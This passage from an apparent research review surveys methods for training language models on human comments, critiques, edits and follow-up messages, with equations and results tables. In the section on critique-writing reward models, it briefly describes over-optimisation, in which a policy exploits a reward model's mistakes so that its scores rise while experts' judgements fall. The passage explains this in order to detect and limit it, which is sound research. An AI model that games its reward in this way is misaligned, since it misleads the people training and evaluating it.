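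To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, some of them new to the project, rank three answers to requests drawn from a set of 140. The three were the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite of it designed to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The answer that met the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore describe the crowd better than its individual members, as expected, since the scores average everyone's ratings. The test also somewhat favoured the criteria, because the researchers had tailored one of the answers to them.

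The full dataset preserves disagreements that the shorter version removes. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks for relevant Islamic context and another asks for no religious commentary unless the user wants it. The first might suit a student of religion and the second an economist. The criteria don't specify who is asking, so a developer can't tell whether the two participants had different values or imagined different situations. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results by subgroup when opinion is split. This would help with differences between people, but not with different guesses about the asker.

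### Do people know why they chose?

CoVal's participants gave their criteria after ranking the answers, as is usual in such studies. Much psychological research suggests that people can invent explanations for choices they have already made. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. To explain their choices, they described nonexistent differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

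*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether something similar happens when people judge chatbot answers. Fifty online participants chose between pairs of answers, then explained some of their choices while seeing only the chosen answer. In four trials per participant, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

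The reasons were better than the 91% figure suggests. In 69 trials, the explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though they hadn't reported the swap. In 42, about a fifth, it matched the substitute, so the participant was clearly defending a choice they hadn't made. In 71, over a third, it was too vague to match either answer or be useful ("Good response. I like it"). Wu used language models to classify the explanations, then checked the results by hand. Explanations in unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't filter them out by length or writing time.

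The set-up probably made swaps easier to miss than in ordinary labelling, where both answers often stay on the screen. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake. A clinician who needs the technical answer for a meeting would be more likely to notice the swap.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge under different conditions. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the real weights from each person's choices. The correlation between a person's ratings and these weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one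 attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had studied the same choices and were offered money for accuracy. This suggests that people have some introspective knowledge that others couldn't infer from the choices alone. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a decision.

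The two findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about a pattern over 100 choices and supplied a list of attributes, while Wu asked for a free-text explanation of a single choice. If the difference in method matters, developers should get more reliable reasons by asking people to rate a list of features after many comparisons than by asking for a sentence after each one. But a list is less expressive and would miss the unusual reasons that only a comment could reveal. Wu recommends asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which would at least stop them from fitting the criteria to the choice.

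Reasons that describe the situation may depend less on introspection. A clinician can easily know that they are about to brief the ward team, and a reward model can use that fact as context even if the clinician chose the technical answer because it was shorter. Neither Wu nor Morris and colleagues tested statements of this kind, and people may still leave out parts of a situation that they don't realise are affecting them. The shoppers could have reported where each pair of stockings lay, but it didn't occur to them that the position mattered. A labelling program has to record such influences itself, for example by logging which answer appeared on the right.

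## How can a model be trained on comments and corrections?

People often comment on an answer without comparing it with another. A clinician who has read only the technical answer about warfarin might write, "It should say what to give instead of ibuprofen", or add the missing line themselves. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so a training system has to turn the comment or edit into a score or into an example for the policy to imitate.

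Developers can train a model on comments and corrections in four main ways. They can train a reward model to write critiques like the clinician's before it scores an answer. They can have the policy revise its answer after reading the critique, then train it to give the revised answer without the critique. They can also train the policy to predict the critique, or train on the edited answer. In most recent experiments, a stronger language model or a program supplied the comments, so the results are limited evidence about feedback from people.

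### Reward models that write critiques

A language model can serve as a reward model by writing an assessment that ends in a score. A developer collects an expert's written assessments and trains the model to predict them word by word, as with any other text. The reward model then writes its own critique of each new answer, and the training program uses the score at the end as the reward.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this for work that experts can judge only in small quantities. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. Stronger models replaced the human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 critiquing and scoring the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the plans. Each reward model was built from the same model as the policy it trained.

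The main danger is over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while the expert's fall. Ye and Benton's basic loop was designed to catch this:

1. Train the policy against the reward model for 50 steps, then have the expert score about 100 outputs.
2. Repeat until the expert's scores fall noticeably, then stop.
3. Collect fresh critiques of what the policy now writes.
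4. Update the reward model with these critiques and resume training.

The critiques have to be fresh because a reward model can agree with the expert about early outputs and disagree about later ones. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an output and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the reward model rates that output above the average for the same request. The expert's score should therefore rise while the two tend to prefer the same outputs. In the experiments, this agreement weakened as the policy trained.

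Ye and Benton measured success by the share of a performance gap that each method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{direct}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

$J_{\text{start}}$ is the expert's average score for the policy before training. $J_{\text{direct}}$ is the average score after the policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 expert assessments. The gap between them was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that recovered 80% of the gap for stories raised the score by about 31 points.

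| How the reward model used critiques | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, lighter settings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, heaviest setting | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Putting critiques in the prompt, mostly as a marking guide, helped the weaker model but gave Haiku no advantage over a reward model that had only the expert's instructions. Fine-tuning worked much better, and the fine-tuned reward models were robust enough that the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule, without waiting for over-optimisation.

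For the stories, they also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the heaviest setting. The policy began to over-optimise against this model within 200 steps of every update, whereas the heaviest setting with full critiques ran for 800 steps between updates. Another reward model, trained on the critiques without the scores, did as well as one trained on both. This is good evidence that the critiques contained information the scores lacked, but some of the difference may come from the format, because the score-only model gave a number directly while the others wrote an assessment first. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

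### Revising the answer, then doing without the critique

Researchers can also give a critique directly to the policy. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a request, read a critique by the much larger Qwen3-235B, and write a second answer. Rewarding both answers in the ordinary way made the model better at using critiques but barely improved its first answers. Users usually want a good first answer, so the researchers trained the model to produce the second answer from the original request alone.

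In their notation, $x_0$ is the request, $y_0$ the first answer and $y_1$ the revision. The update follows

$$A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0), \qquad A(y_1) = R(x_0,y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_0,y_0^i)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ is the change to the policy that would make the revision more likely as a first answer. The multiplier $A$ is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the $N$ first attempts. If one of four first attempts is right and the critiques lead to four correct revisions, each revision has a multiplier of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If the program instead subtracted the average reward of the revisions, as is common, all four multipliers would be zero and the model would learn nothing from its corrected answers.

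The researchers' second method trains the policy to predict the critique $c_0$ from the request $x_0$ and the answer $y_0$, by adding the penalty $-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$ to ordinary reinforcement learning. This helps most when success is rare. A model that solves 1% of problems needs about 100 attempts to get one reward, but it can learn something from the critique of every failure. The trained model can also critique its own answers later, when nobody else is there to do it.

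The baseline in the table is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All scores are for first answers, written without a critique.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, critique and second answer | Learn the revision | Predict the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
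| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest when the test closely resembled the training tasks. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the model that learned from its revisions did worse on both logic puzzles and maths. This is a better test of the critiques' value than the comparison with GRPO, because the model still got a second attempt and only the content of the feedback changed.

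Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, left out the revision. Their method has the model reread its original attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and measures how the feedback changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word):

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, then $A_t$ is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. In one example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The method targeted the code that set the end of the range and left most of the rest alone.

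The main test used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with runtime errors and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems after this training and 41.2% after GRPO, and the training matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Error messages accounted for only part of the gain, because the training also used the model's own successful solutions to the same problem when it had any. In a shorter comparison, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The method worked better on larger models and did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters, probably because a weak model can't identify where the feedback applies.

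A single critique may show only one way to fail. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore put all the failed answers to a request, with their critiques, into one prompt and had the policy write revisions from it. If almost all the original answers had failed, the training program replaced one of them with a successful revision, so that the policy had a successful example to learn from. Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques for chat and writing tasks, while the critiques for maths drew on the correct answers.

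GPT-4o judged the results on five chat and writing benchmarks. Trained with this method, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.19, compared with 40.92 for the best baseline, which used one critique at a time. But almost half of that lead comes from a single length-adjusted win rate of 69.67, which may be a misprint. Elsewhere the paper reports a 12.7% gain on this measure over a baseline of 43.19, which implies a score of about 48.7. With that score, the lead would be 5.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, the lead was 2.2 points. The method matched GRPO with pairwise rewards in less than half as many training steps. Leaving out the critiques cut the average on these tasks by 18.9%, and leaving out the other failed attempts cut it by 12.2%. On the programming problems, the method scored 47.7%, about the same as the 47.5% Huang and colleagues report for the method of Hübotter and colleagues.

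All these methods assume that the improved answer is better for everyone who sends the same request. This is reasonable when the improvement fixes a program that crashes. But suppose the clinician's comment is "I'm taking this to the ward team", and the policy rewrites its answer for nurses. If it is then trained to give that answer without seeing the comment, the next layperson to ask about warfarin will get the version for nurses. To avoid this, a developer would have to separate out what the comment reveals about the situation and keep that in the prompt during training. None of these three studies did so.

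### Learning from edits

An edit shows what the person wanted as well as what was wrong. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) identify three training signals in a single edit. Let $y$ be the assistant's draft for request $x$, and $y'$ the version the user keeps.

- **An example to imitate.** Training raises the probability of $y'$. This works well if the user fixed everything, but it teaches the remaining faults if they stopped early.
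- **A preference.** Training treats $y'$ as the winner and $y$ as the loser, which requires only that the edit improved the draft.
- **A cost.** The system counts the changes needed to turn $y$ into $y'$, learns to predict that number for new drafts, and trains the policy to keep it low.

The size of an edit can be misleading, because adding "not" to "you can take ibuprofen" changes only one word but corrects a dangerous mistake. Misra and colleagues prove that the three approaches have different strengths, depending on the users and the data. They recommend training a policy with each approach, then choosing among the policies during use based on how much people edit each one's drafts. This did better than any single approach in tests with simulated users, whose preferences the system had to infer from their edits.

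One advantage of real edits is that users make them for their own purposes. The person editing is usually the person who asked, and has a reason to get the text right. The request can also include context such as the rest of the document or the user's calendar. But the theory still assumes one ideal policy, $\pi_\star$, for each recorded request:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

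The left side is the ratio of how often users change $y$ into $y'$ to how often they make the opposite change. If clinicians add the mechanism to answers about warfarin as often as laypeople delete it, the ratio is 1, and the system rates the two versions as equally good. As with comparisons, the system can serve both groups only if it has a record of who is asking.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) shows a simple way to record more context. The system drafts plans and emails, and uses a language model to summarise each of the user's edits and the stage of work when it was made. In one example, the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" in a first email to someone about available dates. With that note, a system could learn that the user prefers "Thanks" in first messages, without applying that preference to every email.

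Developers who lack human edits often use a model to generate edits instead. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a translation model, the team had a stronger language model correct its drafts and kept the corrections that improved an automatic quality score. Such edits may differ from people's. When *LangMark* (2025) compared corrections to machine translations by several models and human linguists, even the model that edited most made fewer changes than the linguists.

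### What simulated feedback can and cannot show

Simulated feedback is a good way to test whether text carries more information per label than a score. Researchers can have the same source assess the same output in both forms, then train on one or the other, as Ye and Benton did. They can also remove the content of a critique and leave everything else unchanged, as Song and colleagues did. Neither test needs a person, because both examine whether words help a model learn a standard that a score only partly describes.

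Testing whether feedback captures context is different. Let $z$ be a person's situation, such as being a clinician who is about to brief a ward. That person's critique, $c$, depends on the request, the answer and $z$. A simulated expert receives only the request, the answer and some general instructions. If the researchers vary none of these instructions with $z$, then

$$I(c; z \mid x, y) = 0$$

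where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that once the system has the request and the answer, the critique can't reveal anything more about the situation. Claude Opus might write that a ward team would need an alternative painkiller, but it would be guessing, and the policy could in principle have made the same guess from the request.

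Researchers can instead give the simulator an invented situation or preference, as in the tests by Misra and colleagues. This can show whether a training method can use context that appears in comments or edits. But because the researchers decide what the simulated user has to reveal, they can't learn from these tests how often real clinicians mention the ward meeting, or whether they describe it clearly enough to help.

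Simulated experts are also probably more consistent than real ones. Ye and Benton used the same model to write the critiques and to measure the final improvement, and they acknowledge that this simplifies real experts' preferences. A policy that has learned one model's preferences in short stories may get high scores from that model without pleasing a varied group of readers.

### Critiques and edits written by people

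The largest test of human-written feedback in this report is *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries critiqued 81,642 answers, writing two to ten sentences per critique, and separate groups edited 14,461 answers to follow the critiques. The researchers trained one model to write such critiques and another to apply them, then used both to improve a third model's drafts.

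The system raised Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 85.0 to 87.0. Producing many drafts and critiques and choosing the best result raised it to 92.7. In a small test, human judges rated the improved answers better on 16 requests, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. The contribution of the critiques was less clear. An editing model trained without them scored lower on Arena Hard than one trained with them (84.5 against 86.4), but higher on the easier requests of AlpacaEval (67.4 against 64.4). A person's comment may be unnecessary when the fault is obvious.

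Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained models to give the improved answers unaided. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Most of that gain may come from copying a better model, since Nemotron wrote the original drafts and already scored 85.0. The training raised Nemotron's own score to 88.4.

Two later studies used human critiques from HelpSteer3 to train reward models that write their own critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models often choose the right answer for reasons that don't match a person's, as in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those by a specialised 7B reward model. They therefore gave the reward model extra credit when its main points overlapped with the human critique. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy averaged 63.4% with this credit and 61.6% without it.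 (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) According to four AI judges, a policy trained with the new reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39% against a policy whose reward model had learned only from preferences.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turned the critiques into checklists. They had 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. Qwen3.7-Max converted the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, and a second model learned to write such lists for any pair. If the reward model's critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

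$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If three points are right, one is missing and one is wrong, the score is $6/9$, or 0.67. The reward model received this score as a bonus only when it also chose the preferred answer. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitate the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
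| Preferences only, all 60,000 pairs | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Overlap with human critiques (the 2026 method of Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklists from human critiques | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating whole critiques was very effective for Ye and Benton, but in this rerun it did little and made the smaller model worse. The comparison is loose because imitation used a fifth of the data and the tasks differed. One plausible reason for the different results is that the simulated expert was a single assessor who wrote out the deliberation behind each score, while the human critiques were short and came from thousands of people. The overlap method also did almost no better than preferences in the rerun.

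The checklists added about three points, and accuracy rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preferences. So human text seems to carry information that preferences lack. However, each added critique came with a checklist written by Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, so some of the improvement may have come from that model.

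People wrote these critiques, but the data is poorly suited to capturing their situations. The requests came from other people's conversations with chatbots, so the annotators had no purpose of their own. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also kept only the three critiques of each answer that agreed most about how helpful it was, because outliers tended to be mistaken. This filtering probably improves the data for a general assistant. But if four laypeople found the plain answer about warfarin perfectly helpful and one clinician found it only slightly helpful, they would discard the clinician's critique.

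## What can a conversation reveal that a single judgement cannot?

Unlike the HelpSteer3 annotators, a person talking to an assistant usually has a purpose of their own. The assistant can ask about it, or a developer can try to infer it later from the person's follow-up messages. Metz and colleagues had this kind of interaction in mind when they suggested that richer feedback could capture context.

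### Which question to ask

The best question is the one that leaves the least uncertainty, on average, about what the person wants. If $W$ stands for the answer that suits the asker, the expected gain from question $q$ is

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(W) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(W \mid a)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible replies $a$.

Suppose 20% of the people who ask about ibuprofen and warfarin are clinicians, and a quarter of those are writing for patients, so they want the same plain answer as laypeople. The other 15% of askers need the technical answer, and the uncertainty about which answer any one asker needs is 0.61 bits. Asking "Are you a clinician?" removes 0.45 bits on average, because it doesn't identify which clinicians are writing for patients. Asking "Who is going to read this?" removes all 0.61 bits. A million anonymous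 comparisons could establish that exactly 15% of askers want the technical answer, but the uncertainty about the next asker would still be 0.61 bits.

Questions also take time and can annoy people. With the utilities used earlier (1.0 for those who need the technical answer, 0.1 for those who prefer the plain one), giving each person the right answer raises average utility by 0.085 over giving everyone the technical answer, which is the better choice if everyone gets the same one. If the time and annoyance of a question lower average utility by more than 0.085, the system shouldn't ask it.

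Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, frame the same trade-off as minimising the sum of the person's time and effort and the mismatch between the system's predictions and the person's choices. For their method, generative active task elicitation, they prompted GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, given the conversation so far, without calculating information gain. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples for the person to judge. After five minutes, GPT-4 received the transcript and predicted how the person would answer new cases.

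Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered questions from GPT-4, others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and some of those assigned to articles labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. The differences were statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

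A conversation can bring up cases that people don't think of when they describe their own preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A question can also distinguish between purposes that the same words could describe. Someone who says they like tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve.

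### Turning the answers into a reward

GPT-4 in that study only made predictions. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a conversation as the reward model itself. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent collect apples on a grid shared with other agents, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. The dialogue had four steps:

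1. The program groups scenes by similarity and shows the person one from each group. The person says whether the behaviour is respectful and why.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5) guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and can go back and revise their earlier comments.
3. The model estimates the probability that each scene in a second set is respectful, $p_1$, or disrespectful, $p_0$. The program asks about the scene with the highest uncertainty, $U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$. A scene at 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, and one at 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1.
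4. To score new behaviour, the model reads the whole conversation and a description of the scene. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is more probable than "disrespectful" and 0 otherwise.

A second study asked nine people what a driverless car should do when every option harms somebody. Blair and colleagues compared the full dialogue with a version that omitted the reflection in step 2, and with small neural networks trained on people's labels.

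| Reward model | Examples per person | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without reflection | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight, so 50% is chance.)

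The pooled network did worst where people disagreed most. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people used the same set. People agreed more about the car, and the pooled labels worked well there.

The dialogue needed few examples, but it took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second, while labelling 50 scenes took 14 and 12 minutes. At that rate, the 30 labels that produced 79% accuracy on the car took about seven minutes. So for a stable preference about simple scenes, labelling may be the better use of a person's time. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably infer more from the same conversation.

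### Asking what matters in which situation

Both studies mainly recorded a person's general criteria. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tied each criterion to a situation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them a choice of three difficult requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

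A GPT-4 interviewer asked each participant what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied. If someone answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protected, or asked for a time when they had acted on it. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, such as whether the chatbot can help the girl find people with more life experience. The participant could edit the card. Participants also read short stories in which a person moved from one card's value to another's, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. Each vote applied to a stated context, such as "when advising someone in distress".

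The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links between them. The researchers found the leading values in each context with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which follows chains of votes. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D gets credit for both. In the abortion case, a value contributed by a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top under this method as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one example, but it suggests that the process can use people's experience without requiring credentials.

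Almost everyone (97%) arrived at a card, and 89% felt well represented and thought the graph was fair. These figures show that people accepted the process, but not that a chatbot trained on the graph would serve them better.

Participants endorsed cards written for their own scenario about as often as cards written for the other two (38.2% and 38.3% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards contained little that was specific to the situation. The program had picked cards close to each participant's own, which would also hide differences between scenarios.

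For the warfarin question, a card might include an instruction to check whether the reader has to explain the answer to others. The instruction would apply to both the ward briefing and the leaflet, so the assistant would still have to find out which one the clinician was preparing.

### Learning from what people write next

Most conversations with chatbots contain no interview, but people often react to an answer by asking for something different. *UPSHIFT* (2026) spells out the assumption behind learning from these reactions: on average, people intervene to get a response they expect to like better. If $R_u$ is user $u$'s satisfaction, $x_0$ the original request, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ the responses before and after a message that contains feedback, then

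$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0)\big] > 0$$

This can fail in any particular conversation because the model may misunderstand the message, the user may have changed their goal, or the message may just be the next step of the task.

A developer therefore has to separate feedback from everything else users write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, and 27% repeated the same request with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?". Another 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

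The sorting is error-prone. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand, using six categories: praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for clarification, and no feedback. GPT-4o-mini chose the right category only 49% of the time. A 2026 model would probably do better, but the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.60), so some messages are ambiguous to people too.

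Jin and colleagues turned the feedback into training data by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's message. The rewrite became the winner of a pair and the original the loser. A language model also summarised each user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, $p$. The policy then learned from each pair with the persona as an input:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

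Here $y^+$ is the rewrite, $y^-$ is the original, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the policy from before training. The penalty falls as the policy shifts probability from the original to the rewrite, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it falls. Because $p$ appears in every term, the model can learn to use the rewritten style with users like this one without using it with everybody.

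A second method needs no follow-up message. The policy generates 64 answers to a request, a reward model given the persona scores them, and training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. For the test, OpenAI's o3 read the earlier conversations of 100 users and compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new answer won, first without a persona in the prompt and then with one.

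| Training | Fits the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 / 39.8 | 32.5 / 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5 / 54.6 | 46.3 / 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6 / 62.5 | 52.0 / 54.9 |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 / 62.3 | 51.3 / 52.5 |

The persona barely helped the untrained model, but it added eight points on fit after training with guided rewrites. This is some of the better evidence that a record of past conversations can supply personal context. Its main weakness is that o3 inferred each user's tastes from the same history that produced the persona, and the users themselves did not judge the answers. However, ten outside participants preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's about 73% of the time.

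The training conversations were also partly artificial, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. As a result, people's complaints followed answers that those people had never seen. This may partly explain why the overall gain from guided rewrites fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 without a reward model to discard poor rewrites.

### Why the signal looks noisy

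Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini answer requests again, either from scratch or after reading the user's complaint, and trained two 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. But on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8.

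One of their explanations is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to act on unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. One would expect this if much of the feedback was specific to the person who gave it, like the clinician's comment about the ward team.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with simulated feedback explaining the fix, while the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. A stronger model also compared the versions written with and without feedback. When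 only the version written with feedback had dealt with a real complaint, the stronger model chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

The results on planted errors are convincing, but those on real complaints are weaker. The test was whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which obviously favours a model that has read it. The automatic verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check ($\kappa = 0.24$). Still, the judge's failure makes sense if it had only the original request, since the user's wishes came in the next message. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect. When their reward model scored answers on the request alone, it preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written from scratch 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the reward model also had the complaint, so even then the answer written with the complaint had no advantage.

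In the 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini whether each complaint contained a lesson for everybody who might send the same request. Gemini judged that only 47.9% did, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In a typical complaint without such a lesson, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The researchers removed these complaints, which is sensible when training a general assistant. But the result suggests that around half of the complaints people make in ordinary use concern their own tastes or circumstances, and a system that records context should keep those.

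Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skipped both the sorting and the filtering. They applied the self-distillation method from the previous section to 14,000 WildChat conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five benchmark scores. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding requests. So raw follow-ups can help on average. However, these benchmarks don't measure whether the model gives laypeople answers suited to nurses. The experiments on adapting to individuals also used simulated users.

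In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) also used self-distillation from the customer's next message, with logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. But they gave the model in training the customer's profile, recent preferences and shopping history as well, so it can learn to apply what it learns from one customer only to customers with similar records. One of their feedback categories covers requirements that the assistant could have worked out from the profile.

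*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) goes further and trains an assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft, then revise the draft before sending it. This could spare the clinician from having to complain, but only if something earlier in the conversation hinted at the ward meeting. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask.

### Do the questions shape the answers?

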